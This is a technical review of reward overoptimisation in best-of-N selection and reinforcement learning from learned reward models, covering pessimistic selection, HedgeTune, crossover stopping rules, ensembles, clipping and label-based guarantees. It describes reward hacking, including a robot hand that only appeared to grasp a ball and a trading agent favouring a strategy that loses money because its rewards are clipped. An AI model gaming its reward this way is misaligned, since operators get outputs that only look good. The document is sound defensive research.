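The table shows how β changes the result when five outputs are equally likely under the base policy (own arithmetic).

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 12% | 16% | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| β = 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| β = 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

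The penalty protects against errors because, under any policy, the average size of the error is at most

√(average squared likelihood ratio × mean squared error),

with both averages taken over the base policy. A policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't be badly misled by a score that is accurate on average, wherever the errors are.

The theory compares the algorithm with some better policy that the operator would like to match. The result depends on *coverage*, which Huang and colleagues measure by C, the average likelihood ratio of that better policy over its own outputs. If the better policy draws at random from good outputs that make up 1% of the base policy, C is 100. A high C means that the base policy rarely produces good outputs. Let ε be the square root of the mean squared error. The algorithm's shortfall in true value is then at most a constant times

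√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

The second term is the shortfall from too much caution, and the third is the shortfall from too little. The best choice, β = ε/√C, gives a shortfall proportional to √C·ε. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

For best-of-N, the corresponding bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of N. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound for pessimism also falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bound for best-of-N falls by a factor of only 100. This is because N sets both how many outputs the system searches and how strongly the score influences its choice. In the pessimistic algorithm, β alone sets the score's influence, so for a fixed β the guarantee holds however large N becomes. Best-of-N can match the better rate if the desired policy never makes any output much more likely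 than the base policy does.

The operator knows neither ε nor C, and so can't know the best β, but can use labels to choose a safe one. If scores run from 0 to R, no likelihood ratio exceeds 1 + R/β once N is large enough to determine λ accurately, so the cap from the previous section applies. After 60 clean labels, a 20% tolerance allows a ratio of up to 4.1, so β must be at least 0.32R (own derivation).

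### How well pessimistic selection works

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its advantage over best-of-N was clearest with the weakest of four reward models. On GSM8K, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained slightly more, 13.1% compared with 12.4%.

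Pessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model for Phi-3-Mini, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because N stayed at 8,192 while β was set to the best value for each combination, which an operator would not know in advance. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well in that case.

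The algorithm does poorly in the glitch example because it uses the size of each score, which gives a glitched output with a score near 100 an enormous weight. Even at the best β, the mean true value is only about 1.05, compared with 2.44 for the best quantilizer, which uses only the ranking. Capping scores at 3 before applying the algorithm raises the mean to about 2.37 (own arithmetic). The theory assumes a fixed range of scores, and in this example the result depends heavily on the range chosen.

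### Are the worst cases too implausible?

Critics object that worst-case rules give up performance to guard against distributions nobody expects. The worst distribution for Cantelli's inequality has only two values, which looks artificial. In EcoAnt, Canary earned 81 points, while a method that limited the violation rate directly earned 203 with a violation rate of 3.0%, not far above the 2% limit.

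Yet a software fault can produce such a distribution, as in the glitch example. The operator should therefore judge a worst case by whether something could plausibly cause it, rather than by whether its shape is smooth and familiar.

One reply to the objection is to choose a better set of distributions. If the operator knows that the distribution of errors has a single peak, the margin for a 5% exceedance rate falls from 4.36 standard deviations to 2.81. Bai and colleagues narrow the set with conditions on the shape of the tail. But a glitch adds a second peak, so an operator who assumes a single peak isn't guarding against glitches. Lam and Qian avoid this kind of assumption by using held-out data to choose the set's size, but their method can't detect a glitch that is missing from those data.

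Another reply is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a setting's result and the best result possible under the same distribution. Suppose the operator considers two possibilities, the one-in-1,000 glitch and no glitch, and is willing to keep any share down to 0.1% (own arithmetic).

| Rule | Share kept | Mean true value with the glitch | Mean true value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
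| Best worst result | 0.85% | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.3% | 2.11 | 3.05 |

The regret rule gives up 0.33 if there is a glitch and gains the same amount if there isn't. This compromise is attractive when both possibilities are credible, but the rule's answer depends on settings that the operator doesn't choose. If the operator also considered shares down to 0.05%, the possible gain without a glitch would be larger, and the rule would keep only about 0.26%.

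Minimising regret also gives a missed gain the same weight as a loss of equal size, so the operator has to include the full harm of a failure in the true value. If each glitched output had a true value of −10, the operator would keep about 0.83% of outputs under the regret rule, instead of 0.3%, and about 3.2% under the worst-result rule.

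## Choosing the number of candidates in best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the operator sets how hard to optimise by choosing a whole number, N, and can measure the effect of that choice. For a given N, the winner's score percentile u has the same distribution in every system, but the *quality curve*, the average true value of outputs at each score percentile, differs between systems. An operator who knew this curve could calculate the winner's mean true value for any N without drawing another candidate.

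### How often the true value can turn

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the hacking threshold with a quality curve proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), where u is the score's percentile as a fraction. Quality rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. With the curve scaled to peak at 1, the mean true value is 0.19 for a single draw and 0.68 for 12 or 13 candidates. It falls back to 0.19 with 156 candidates (own arithmetic), even though the score ranks outputs correctly over more than nine-tenths of its range.

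They distinguish four patterns by the slope of the quality curve at its two ends. If the curve rises at both ends, more candidates always help. If it falls at both, more candidates always hurt. A curve that rises at the bottom and falls at the top produces a hacking threshold. One that falls at the bottom and rises at the top produces what they call *reward grokking*, where the true value first falls and then recovers.

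This classification relies on a theorem that, for any bounded true value, the mean true value changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose outputs have a true value of 1 if they lie between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the score or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The mean true value rises from 0.11 at N = 1 to 0.13 at N = 2, falls to 0.09 at N = 7 and then rises towards 1 (own arithmetic). The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N. For best-of-N, the mean true value can change direction at most as often as the quality curve does (own derivation).

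In the glitch example, the mean true value also changes direction twice as the number of candidates grows, because the quality curve drops where the glitched outputs begin and rises again among them. The mean peaks at 2.29 with about 135 candidates, falls to 0.88 at around 2,600 and then slowly recovers (own arithmetic).

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' *HedgeTune* algorithm estimates the best N from outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u and looks for the N at which a further increase would leave the mean true value unchanged:

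average of V × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) = 0.

The average is over outputs of the base policy. The factor 1 + N ln u is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/N) and negative below, so at N = 100 the equation balances the top 1% of outputs against all the others. The operator solves it with a standard root-finding method and rounds the answer to a whole number.

Solving for a root is risky because the root can be a minimum of the mean true value as well as a maximum. In the reward-grokking pattern, the root is the worst setting (own derivation). An operator can avoid this by using the same labels to estimate the mean true value at every N and choosing the N with the highest estimate.

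The percentiles must also be computed separately for each prompt, because a candidate competes only with others for the same prompt. An operator who labels one output for each of 60 prompts therefore needs scores for enough unlabelled outputs from each prompt to see where the labelled one ranks.

### How many true scores it takes

Khalaf and colleagues give no minimum number of true scores. Best-of-N puts most of its weight on top-ranked outputs, so M true scores of base-policy outputs are about as informative as M(2N − 1)/N² true scores of selected outputs. Sixty are equivalent to about 26 at N = 4, seven at N = 16 and fewer than two at N = 64. Matching 60 scores of selected outputs at N = 64 would take about 1,900 from the base policy (own arithmetic). In the glitch example, most samples of 60 contain no glitch. With such a sample, the estimated true value never declines as N grows, so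 HedgeTune finds no threshold.

In the first experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's scores served as the true values, and the proxy reversed the order of the top 5% to 20% of summaries. The true value of the selected summary rose and then fell as N grew, and HedgeTune found the N at which it peaked.

In the second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, an established reward model trained on human preferences. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and AlpacaRM's scores for the same responses served as the true values. The true value declined more when a quarter of the training labels were wrong or when there was less training data. In some runs it fell from the start, so the best choice was no selection, and a few runs showed reward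 grokking. Khalaf and colleagues found the best settings using the same responses they used to plot the true value, so the results don't show how well a setting chosen from a few labels would do on new prompts.

### Softer ways to select

Whole-number steps in the number of candidates give only coarse control when little optimisation is allowed. An earlier worst-case calculation allowed a KL divergence of only 0.125, which choosing the better of two outputs can already exceed. Khalaf and colleagues introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which makes the number of candidates random. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the highest-scoring of that many outputs. Setting μ to 1.1 gives a divergence of 0.125 (own arithmetic). Best-of-Poisson is also nearly as efficient as possible, with a divergence at most 0.007 above the minimum needed to reach the same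 average percentile.

*Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the experiment with 60,000 summaries, soft selection with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% with about 50 or more candidates, even when the proxy misranked only the top 5%. With the trained reward models, its true value reached the same peak as under the other rules, then stayed almost level as N grew.

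However, the operator needs true scores to find that λ, and Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their turning-point theorem doesn't cover this rule. The earlier worst-case failure bound for best-of-N still holds for any λ, because soft selection can return a failure only if one of the N candidates is a failure (own derivation).

### A contest between correct and incorrect outputs

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N then succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the base policy is right with probability p, about Np candidates are correct and N(1 − p) are incorrect. Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory to describe how the highest score in each group grows with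 N.

Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct output outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many candidates, only the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions matter. Together, these two comparisons give four typical patterns.

| From one candidate to two | Group that dominates the upper tail | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
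| Hurts | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Helps | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Hurts | Incorrect | Falls towards zero |

If the scores of correct and incorrect outputs are both normally distributed, selection favours the group with the higher mean when N is small and the group with the larger standard deviation when N is large. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as N grows if correct outputs score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. Yano and colleagues found this combination in 16 of 18 pairings of a reward model with a set of problems and answers.

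Even when correct outputs dominate the tail of an imperfect, normally distributed score, the chance of failure falls only about as fast as a power of N. With a perfect checker, it would be (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct, and would fall exponentially.

### The crossover and its sensitivity

The highest of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two groups' maxima equal gives the number of candidates at which the incorrect outputs catch up:

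N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct outputs and w for incorrect ones.

The crossover depends exponentially on the inverse square of the difference in spread, σ_w − σ_c, so a small error in that difference can change the crossover by orders of magnitude. With a mean gap of 1 and σ_c = 1, the crossover is about 7 when σ_w is 1.5, about 3,000 when σ_w is 1.25, and above 10^21 when σ_w is 1.1. If the operator labels 30 correct and 30 incorrect outputs and estimates σ_w at 1.25, the 95% interval for the difference in spread runs from −0.16 to 0.66, so the crossover could be as low as 3 or might not exist. With 4,100 labels, the interval for the crossover would still run from about 260 to 270,000 (own arithmetic).

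The crossovers calculated from published measurements vary just as widely. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the average means and variances imply a crossover of about 125 on school mathematics. On harder mathematics, the crossover is about 25,000 when Llama 3 8B writes the answers and has more than 300 digits when Pythia 12B writes them (own arithmetic).

Yano and colleagues describe the crossover as a rough scale, not the exact optimum, although they report that the two agree well on synthetic data. The next table gives exact results for a mean gap of 1, σ_c = 1 and a base policy that is right half the time (own arithmetic).

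| σ_w | Crossover formula | Best N | Accuracy at best N | Accuracy at N = 7 | Accuracy at N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 or 6 | 65% | 64% | 12% |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | about 30 | 74% | 72% | 63% |

The formula's answer changes four-hundredfold between the rows, but the best N changes only about fivefold. An operator who doesn't know which row applies gives up at most about two percentage points of accuracy by comparing 7 candidates. Comparing 3,000 could sacrifice more than 50 points and leave the system far less accurate than the base policy.

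### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues turn the crossover into a stopping rule that needs no labels. Once the system has drawn at least 32 candidates for a question, it fits two normal distributions to their scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct one. If the other group has the larger spread, the system calculates N*, stops as soon as it has drawn that many candidates, and returns the one with the highest score.

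The rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which was false for 11% of the problems. In 1.4% of problems, incorrect answers had the higher mean but correct ones had the larger spread, so the rule can stop before accuracy recovers. In roughly another 10%, incorrect answers had both the higher mean and the larger spread, so accuracy falls from the start, but the rule never stops. Applying the rule only when the means differ by at least 1 reduces the share of problems where it can stop too early from 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

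The groups that the fit finds may also correspond poorly to correctness. For a smaller Skywork reward model, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of scores from correct answers but only 23% of the sets from incorrect answers. In the glitch example, a score near 100 would form a separate high-mean group, so the system would treat that answer as correct and return it.

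Yano and colleagues ran their main tests on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from mathematics and programming benchmarks. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8,192 candidates. The columns for declining problems cover problems where selecting from more candidates eventually lowers accuracy. An operator could not identify these problems in advance.

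| Reward model | All problems: no stopping, stopping | Declining problems at N = 32 | Declining problems at 8,192: no stopping, stopping | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Allen Institute for AI) | 34.3%, 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

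The rule saved a good deal of computation with almost no loss in overall accuracy. On the declining problems, it recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost beyond 32 candidates. Stopping at 32 for every problem would have avoided that loss but lowered accuracy over all problems by 3 to 6 points (own arithmetic). The best N differs from problem to problem, so any single setting is a compromise.

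### Over-optimistic choices in robot control

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot had to complete 60 simulated tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate, without breaking safety rules. Every five control steps, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally.

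Khattar and colleagues deliberately made three inaccurate versions of this simulator. In one, object positions were wrong by about 10 centimetres. In the other two, the arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They used an accurate copy of the simulator to measure how good each chosen movement really was.

| Averages over all 60 tasks | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
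| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, inaccurate simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with the inaccurate simulators still helped on average. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations (own calculation). On some tasks, results were worse with more candidates. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50 attempts) at N = 30 to 70% (35 of 50) at N = 75. This drop could easily be chance, and Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect.

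They also counted the unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe, which is stronger evidence. For the version with misjudged positions, they took a fixed set of decisions with 75 saved candidate movements each. From the first N, they chose the movement with the most predicted progress among those that looked safe. The number of choices that actually broke a rule rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of this rise may come from counting more decisions, because the count leaves out those where no candidate looked safe, and these become rarer as N grows. With the other two simulators, the count rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions can't remove these choices, since the simulator predicts no violation.

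Soft selection at N = 75 helped modestly. With the best of the four strengths tested, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with misjudged positions. The violation rate fell by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so even the largest gain is about 1.5 standard errors if the attempts are independent (own arithmetic). The best strength also differed between simulators, and an operator would not know which to use.

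Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. They borrowed this method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which tunes the weights of several scoring models on a small set of verified samples. With the over-responsive arm, new weights raised safe completion in the tasks near human hands from 34 to 43 of 50 attempts. Across all 57 held-out tasks, however, the new weights made little difference with that arm and worsened results with the under-responsive one.

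### What each rule needs

| Rule | What the operator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | True scores, including many near the top of the ranking | Misses faults that are absent from the labels |
| Stopping at the crossover | Scores only, in two roughly normal groups with the correct one higher | The crossover can be wrong by orders of magnitude |
| Soft selection with a strength fixed in advance | Neither labels nor a fitted shape | Nothing indicates whether the strength is right |
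| Worst-case failure bound | Labels from the base policy | Allows very few candidates |

Only the worst-case bound comes with a guarantee. An operator who finds it too cautious can use Learn then Test to try larger settings, doubling N from 1 to 64. For each of 59 prompts, the system draws 64 candidates, and experts label the winner among the first N at each setting. Each doubling produces a new winner half the time, so testing all seven settings takes about four labels per prompt, or 236 in total. The operator stops at the first N where any winner fails and uses the previous N. With 95% confidence, the failure rate at the chosen N is at most 5% (own derivation).

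Certifying best-of-64 selection at the same tolerance using only base-policy labels would require 3,738 clean labels. In the glitch example, 6.2% of best-of-64 winners are glitched, and the direct test would wrongly approve using 64 candidates only 2.3% of the time (own arithmetic).

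## Why the guarantees weaken for learned reward models

The direct test of best-of-N winners works for any scoring rule, provided the rule, the base policy and the experts' standards stay the same after labelling. These conditions are hard to meet with a learned reward model. Developers train policies on its scores, retrain it on new outputs and use imperfect labels.

### How quickly base-policy labels lose their value

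An operator can reweight labels from the base policy to judge a policy that optimises harder, but the more the two policies differ, the less the labels are worth. Let w be an output's weight, which is its likelihood ratio. If losses don't vary systematically with the weights, reweighting multiplies the variance of the average loss by roughly the mean of w². The *effective sample size* is therefore n divided by that mean. For best-of-N, w is N·u^(N−1) at score percentile u. Averaging w² over all percentiles gives N²/(2N − 1), which leads to the effective sample size already used for HedgeTune:

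n(2N − 1)/N².

For large N this is about 2n/N (own derivation).

Training with a KL penalty can reduce the effective number of labels much more than best-of-n sampling does. If scores are normally distributed and training finds the optimal policy, n labels from the base policy have an effective sample size of n·e^(−2K), where K is the KL divergence. At a divergence of 1.8, the same as for best-of-16, sixty labels are equivalent to only 1.5, compared with about seven under best-of-16. At a divergence of 10, the operator would need about 29 billion base-policy labels to match 60 from the trained policy (own derivation).

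The mean of w² also limits how much selection can magnify errors. It equals the coverage that Huang and colleagues use, calculated for the selecting policy itself. By their inequality, the average size of the error among best-of-16 winners is at most 2.9 times the root-mean-square error under the base policy. At N = 64, the limit is 5.7 times that root-mean-square error (own arithmetic).

As before, the fix is to label outputs from the policy that will be run. For a trained policy, this means collecting new labels as training proceeds.

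### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation continues past the point where it helps. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true value. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies with either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to raise the score of its outputs.

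The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gains fitted these curves:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Under the best-of-N formula, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If it peaks at 100 candidates, it doesn't reach zero until about five million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks (own derivation). Divergence increases at such different rates under the two methods that a limit found for one can't be transferred to the other.

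Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and smaller declines, and the constants changed smoothly with model size. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but training four times on the same data did not. A KL penalty only stopped training earlier and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

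They also used the fitted curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the gain rises by βd log k. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

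### What newer experiments add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true values of outputs are normal with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons tell the system which outputs are better. A fraction p of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. The gain in true value is then at most

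σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and provide no information about the rest. The logarithm arises because the system can at best pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), much more slowly than √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. If p is 1, five hundred times as much data raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37% (own arithmetic).

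Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM). The operator can't turn this into a specific budget, because p is unknown and the bounds are far apart. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper and lower bounds level off at divergences of 13.3 and 6.7, or about 1.6 million and 2,100 candidates (own arithmetic). The theory also doesn't predict a decline in true value, because its proxy is better calibrated than reward models are in practice. That proxy is the average true value given the data, and optimising it harder can't lower the expected true value.

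In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge pairs of stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from Reddit votes, and smaller judges learned from its verdicts. These smaller judges then supplied the preferences for training story-writing policies. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, five of them by a margin clearly above the sampling noise that Raychev and colleagues measured. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. An operator therefore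 can't choose a reward model for optimisation by its accuracy on ordinary outputs alone. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference between them.

Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter policy peak after about 130 training steps, a 4-billion one after about 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run. Both results can hold because steps and divergence are different measures, but a stopping point found on a small policy may not be safe for a larger one.

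Penalising movement away from the starting policy too strongly also lowered the peak gold rating. Under one of the verdict-only judges, the peak was below 400 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest. The best penalty may have been weaker than any tested.

### Why performance falls although the tails look light

Kwa and colleagues attribute such declines to a dependence between error and true value. They suggest that outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open models they measured did not.

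Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average, and suppose that L is normal. The proxy score is L, and the true value is L − (L² − 1)/4, so extra length helps up to L = 2 and then hurts. The score has a correlation of 0.94 with the true value, and the error is light-tailed. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy shifts the whole distribution of L upwards by √2·d. The mean true value is then

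√2·d − d²/2,

which is the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N (own derivation). It peaks at a KL divergence of 2 and returns to zero at 8, where the average answer has L = 4. A sample of 60 base-policy answers would contain one or two with L above 2, but only one sample in about 500 would contain an answer with L above 4 (own arithmetic).

A thin-tailed score therefore gives little protection if optimisation pushes outputs towards a region where the reward model has learned the wrong relationship. The operator can look for such regions by labelling outputs produced at several optimisation strengths and checking whether their true value still rises as optimisation increases.

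### When the raters are wrong

All these experiments assume that the gold score is the true value. In practice, an operator's labels contain errors, and a guarantee on labelled failures doesn't cover failures that raters miss. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. They give the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

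If raters catch a fraction c of the failures, the true failure rate is at most the bound on the labelled failure rate divided by c. If raters label sixty outputs and find no failures, the bound is 4.9% when they catch every failure, 9.7% when they catch half, and 49% when they catch a tenth (own arithmetic). Optimisation can also lower c, because a reward model trained on the raters' labels learns to penalise the failures they notice, and selection then leaves the ones they overlook.

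Buying more labels doesn't cancel out the mistakes that all raters share. These are more dangerous than random mistakes, which partly cancel out, as in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues where noise changed a third of the labels.

The highly rated stories from Raychev and colleagues were not always obviously good. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a policy's best-rated version had the same opening line. When a different language model compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The gold model, which favoured the verdict-only judges, also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared their preferences.

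An operator can estimate c by hiding known failures among the outputs that raters check. If raters catch 18 of 20 planted failures, c is at least 72% with 95% confidence. Combined with 60 clean labels, this limits the true failure rate to 6.8%, with at least 90% confidence overall (own arithmetic). These bounds hold only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as the real ones. Nobody can plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, so the operator should also check some of the outputs that passed more slowly and thoroughly.

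### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models that score the same outputs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes optimising the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average adjusted for uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty by the standard deviation across an ensemble of value estimates and discounts the reward accordingly.

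Averaging reduces only the errors that members don't share. If k models have errors of equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of one model. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50% (own arithmetic).

How the models' scores are combined matters more when errors are rare and large. Suppose five models each have a glitch that adds 100 points to one output in 1,000, and the system draws at random from the top 1% of outputs (own arithmetic).

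| Glitches and combination rule | Mean true value |
|---|---|
| One model | 2.43 |
| Five models, separate glitches, average score | 1.45 |
| Five models, separate glitches, median or lowest score | 2.67 |
| Five models, same glitch, any of these rules | 2.43 |

Averaging the five models' scores makes the result worse because a glitch in any one model adds 20 points to the average, enough to rank the output first, and about five times as many outputs have a glitch in at least one model. Using the median or the lowest score removes almost all glitches that the models don't share. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average would also work, since a glitch in one model raises the average by 20 points and the standard deviation by 40. None of these rules helps when all five models have the same glitch, because it raises all their scores equally.

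*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms: disagreement between judges can help identify errors specific to one judge but doesn't reveal an error they all share. A shared error is harmless if it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, because the answers' ranking stays the same. If it favours some answers over others, a system can still exploit it after the judges' scores are averaged.

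Experiments suggest that shared errors are common. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) analyses several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. Coste and colleagues had found ensembles effective, but they used synthetic preference labels, whereas *Helping or Herding?* used human ones. Synthetic labels come from a gold model whose scores are treated as the truth, so an experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the ensemble. Synthetic tests may therefore make ensembles look better than they are.

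Ensembles of reward models tend to work better when their members have less in common. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ensembles help most when their members already differ before they are fine-tuned as reward models. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had their own small set of added weights resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in a final linear layer.

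Operators can't confirm that an ensemble is safe by checking its models only in pairs. Suppose three models each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs, and any two of them both approve 1% of bad outputs, as they would if their errors were independent. All three could approve the same 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% that independence implies (own arithmetic).

Disagreement among the ensemble's members is therefore a good reason to send an output to an expert, but their agreement doesn't justify skipping the check. The direct test on selected outputs requires no assumption about the members' errors, because the combined score can be tested like any other score.

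### Clipping the score

Many bounds require a known range, and an operator can create one by clipping, which replaces every score above a cap with the cap. But clipping limits only the proxy score. If an output can do unlimited harm, its true value has no lower limit, so the error is still unbounded.

Clipping the true reward changes the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards are clipped. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 2,000 on the remaining day. It loses 1.00 per day on average, but with rewards clipped to between −10 and 10 it appears to gain 0.99, so the agent would prefer it to a safe strategy that earns 0.50 per day (own arithmetic). A guarantee on the clipped losses would be correct but would not show that the strategy loses money on average.

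Clipping the score helps when the high scores are errors. If the operator caps the score at the threshold for the top fraction q of outputs and breaks ties at random, best-of-N can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely, however large N is. As N grows, the system approaches a quantilizer. In the glitch example, capping the score at the threshold for the top 0.85% keeps the mean true value near 2.44 even with thousands of candidates, whereas without a cap it falls to 0.88 (own derivation).

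The operator has to clip each output's score rather than the policy's average score. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the score is heavy-tailed and the objective depends on a bounded function of its average, a policy can nearly maximise the objective while hardly changing its behaviour. Its average true value then stays near the base policy's.

### Reusing calibration data

Developers usually calibrate more than once, because they test a policy, study its failures, retrain the reward model and test again. Prinster and colleagues explain that conformal methods can guarantee coverage for a policy fixed in advance, but lose that guarantee if the operator uses the results to choose the policy.

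Suppose a policy fails on 10% of all prompts and on six of 60 calibration prompts. The developers correct those six answers and nothing else. The policy now has no failures on the same 60 prompts, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of 4.9%, although the failure rate on new prompts is still 10%. Retraining on the six failures would normally improve other answers too, but the developers can't use the old prompts to measure by how much. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. They validated the gold model, the judges and the policies on the same 1,000 pairs of stories or their prompts, so the three measurements are not independent.

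The simplest fix is to use fresh cases for every round. With the Bonferroni correction, five rounds at a 5% tolerance and 95% overall confidence need 90 clean labels each, or 450 in total. When experts have to grade every new output anyway, fresh prompts add little work.

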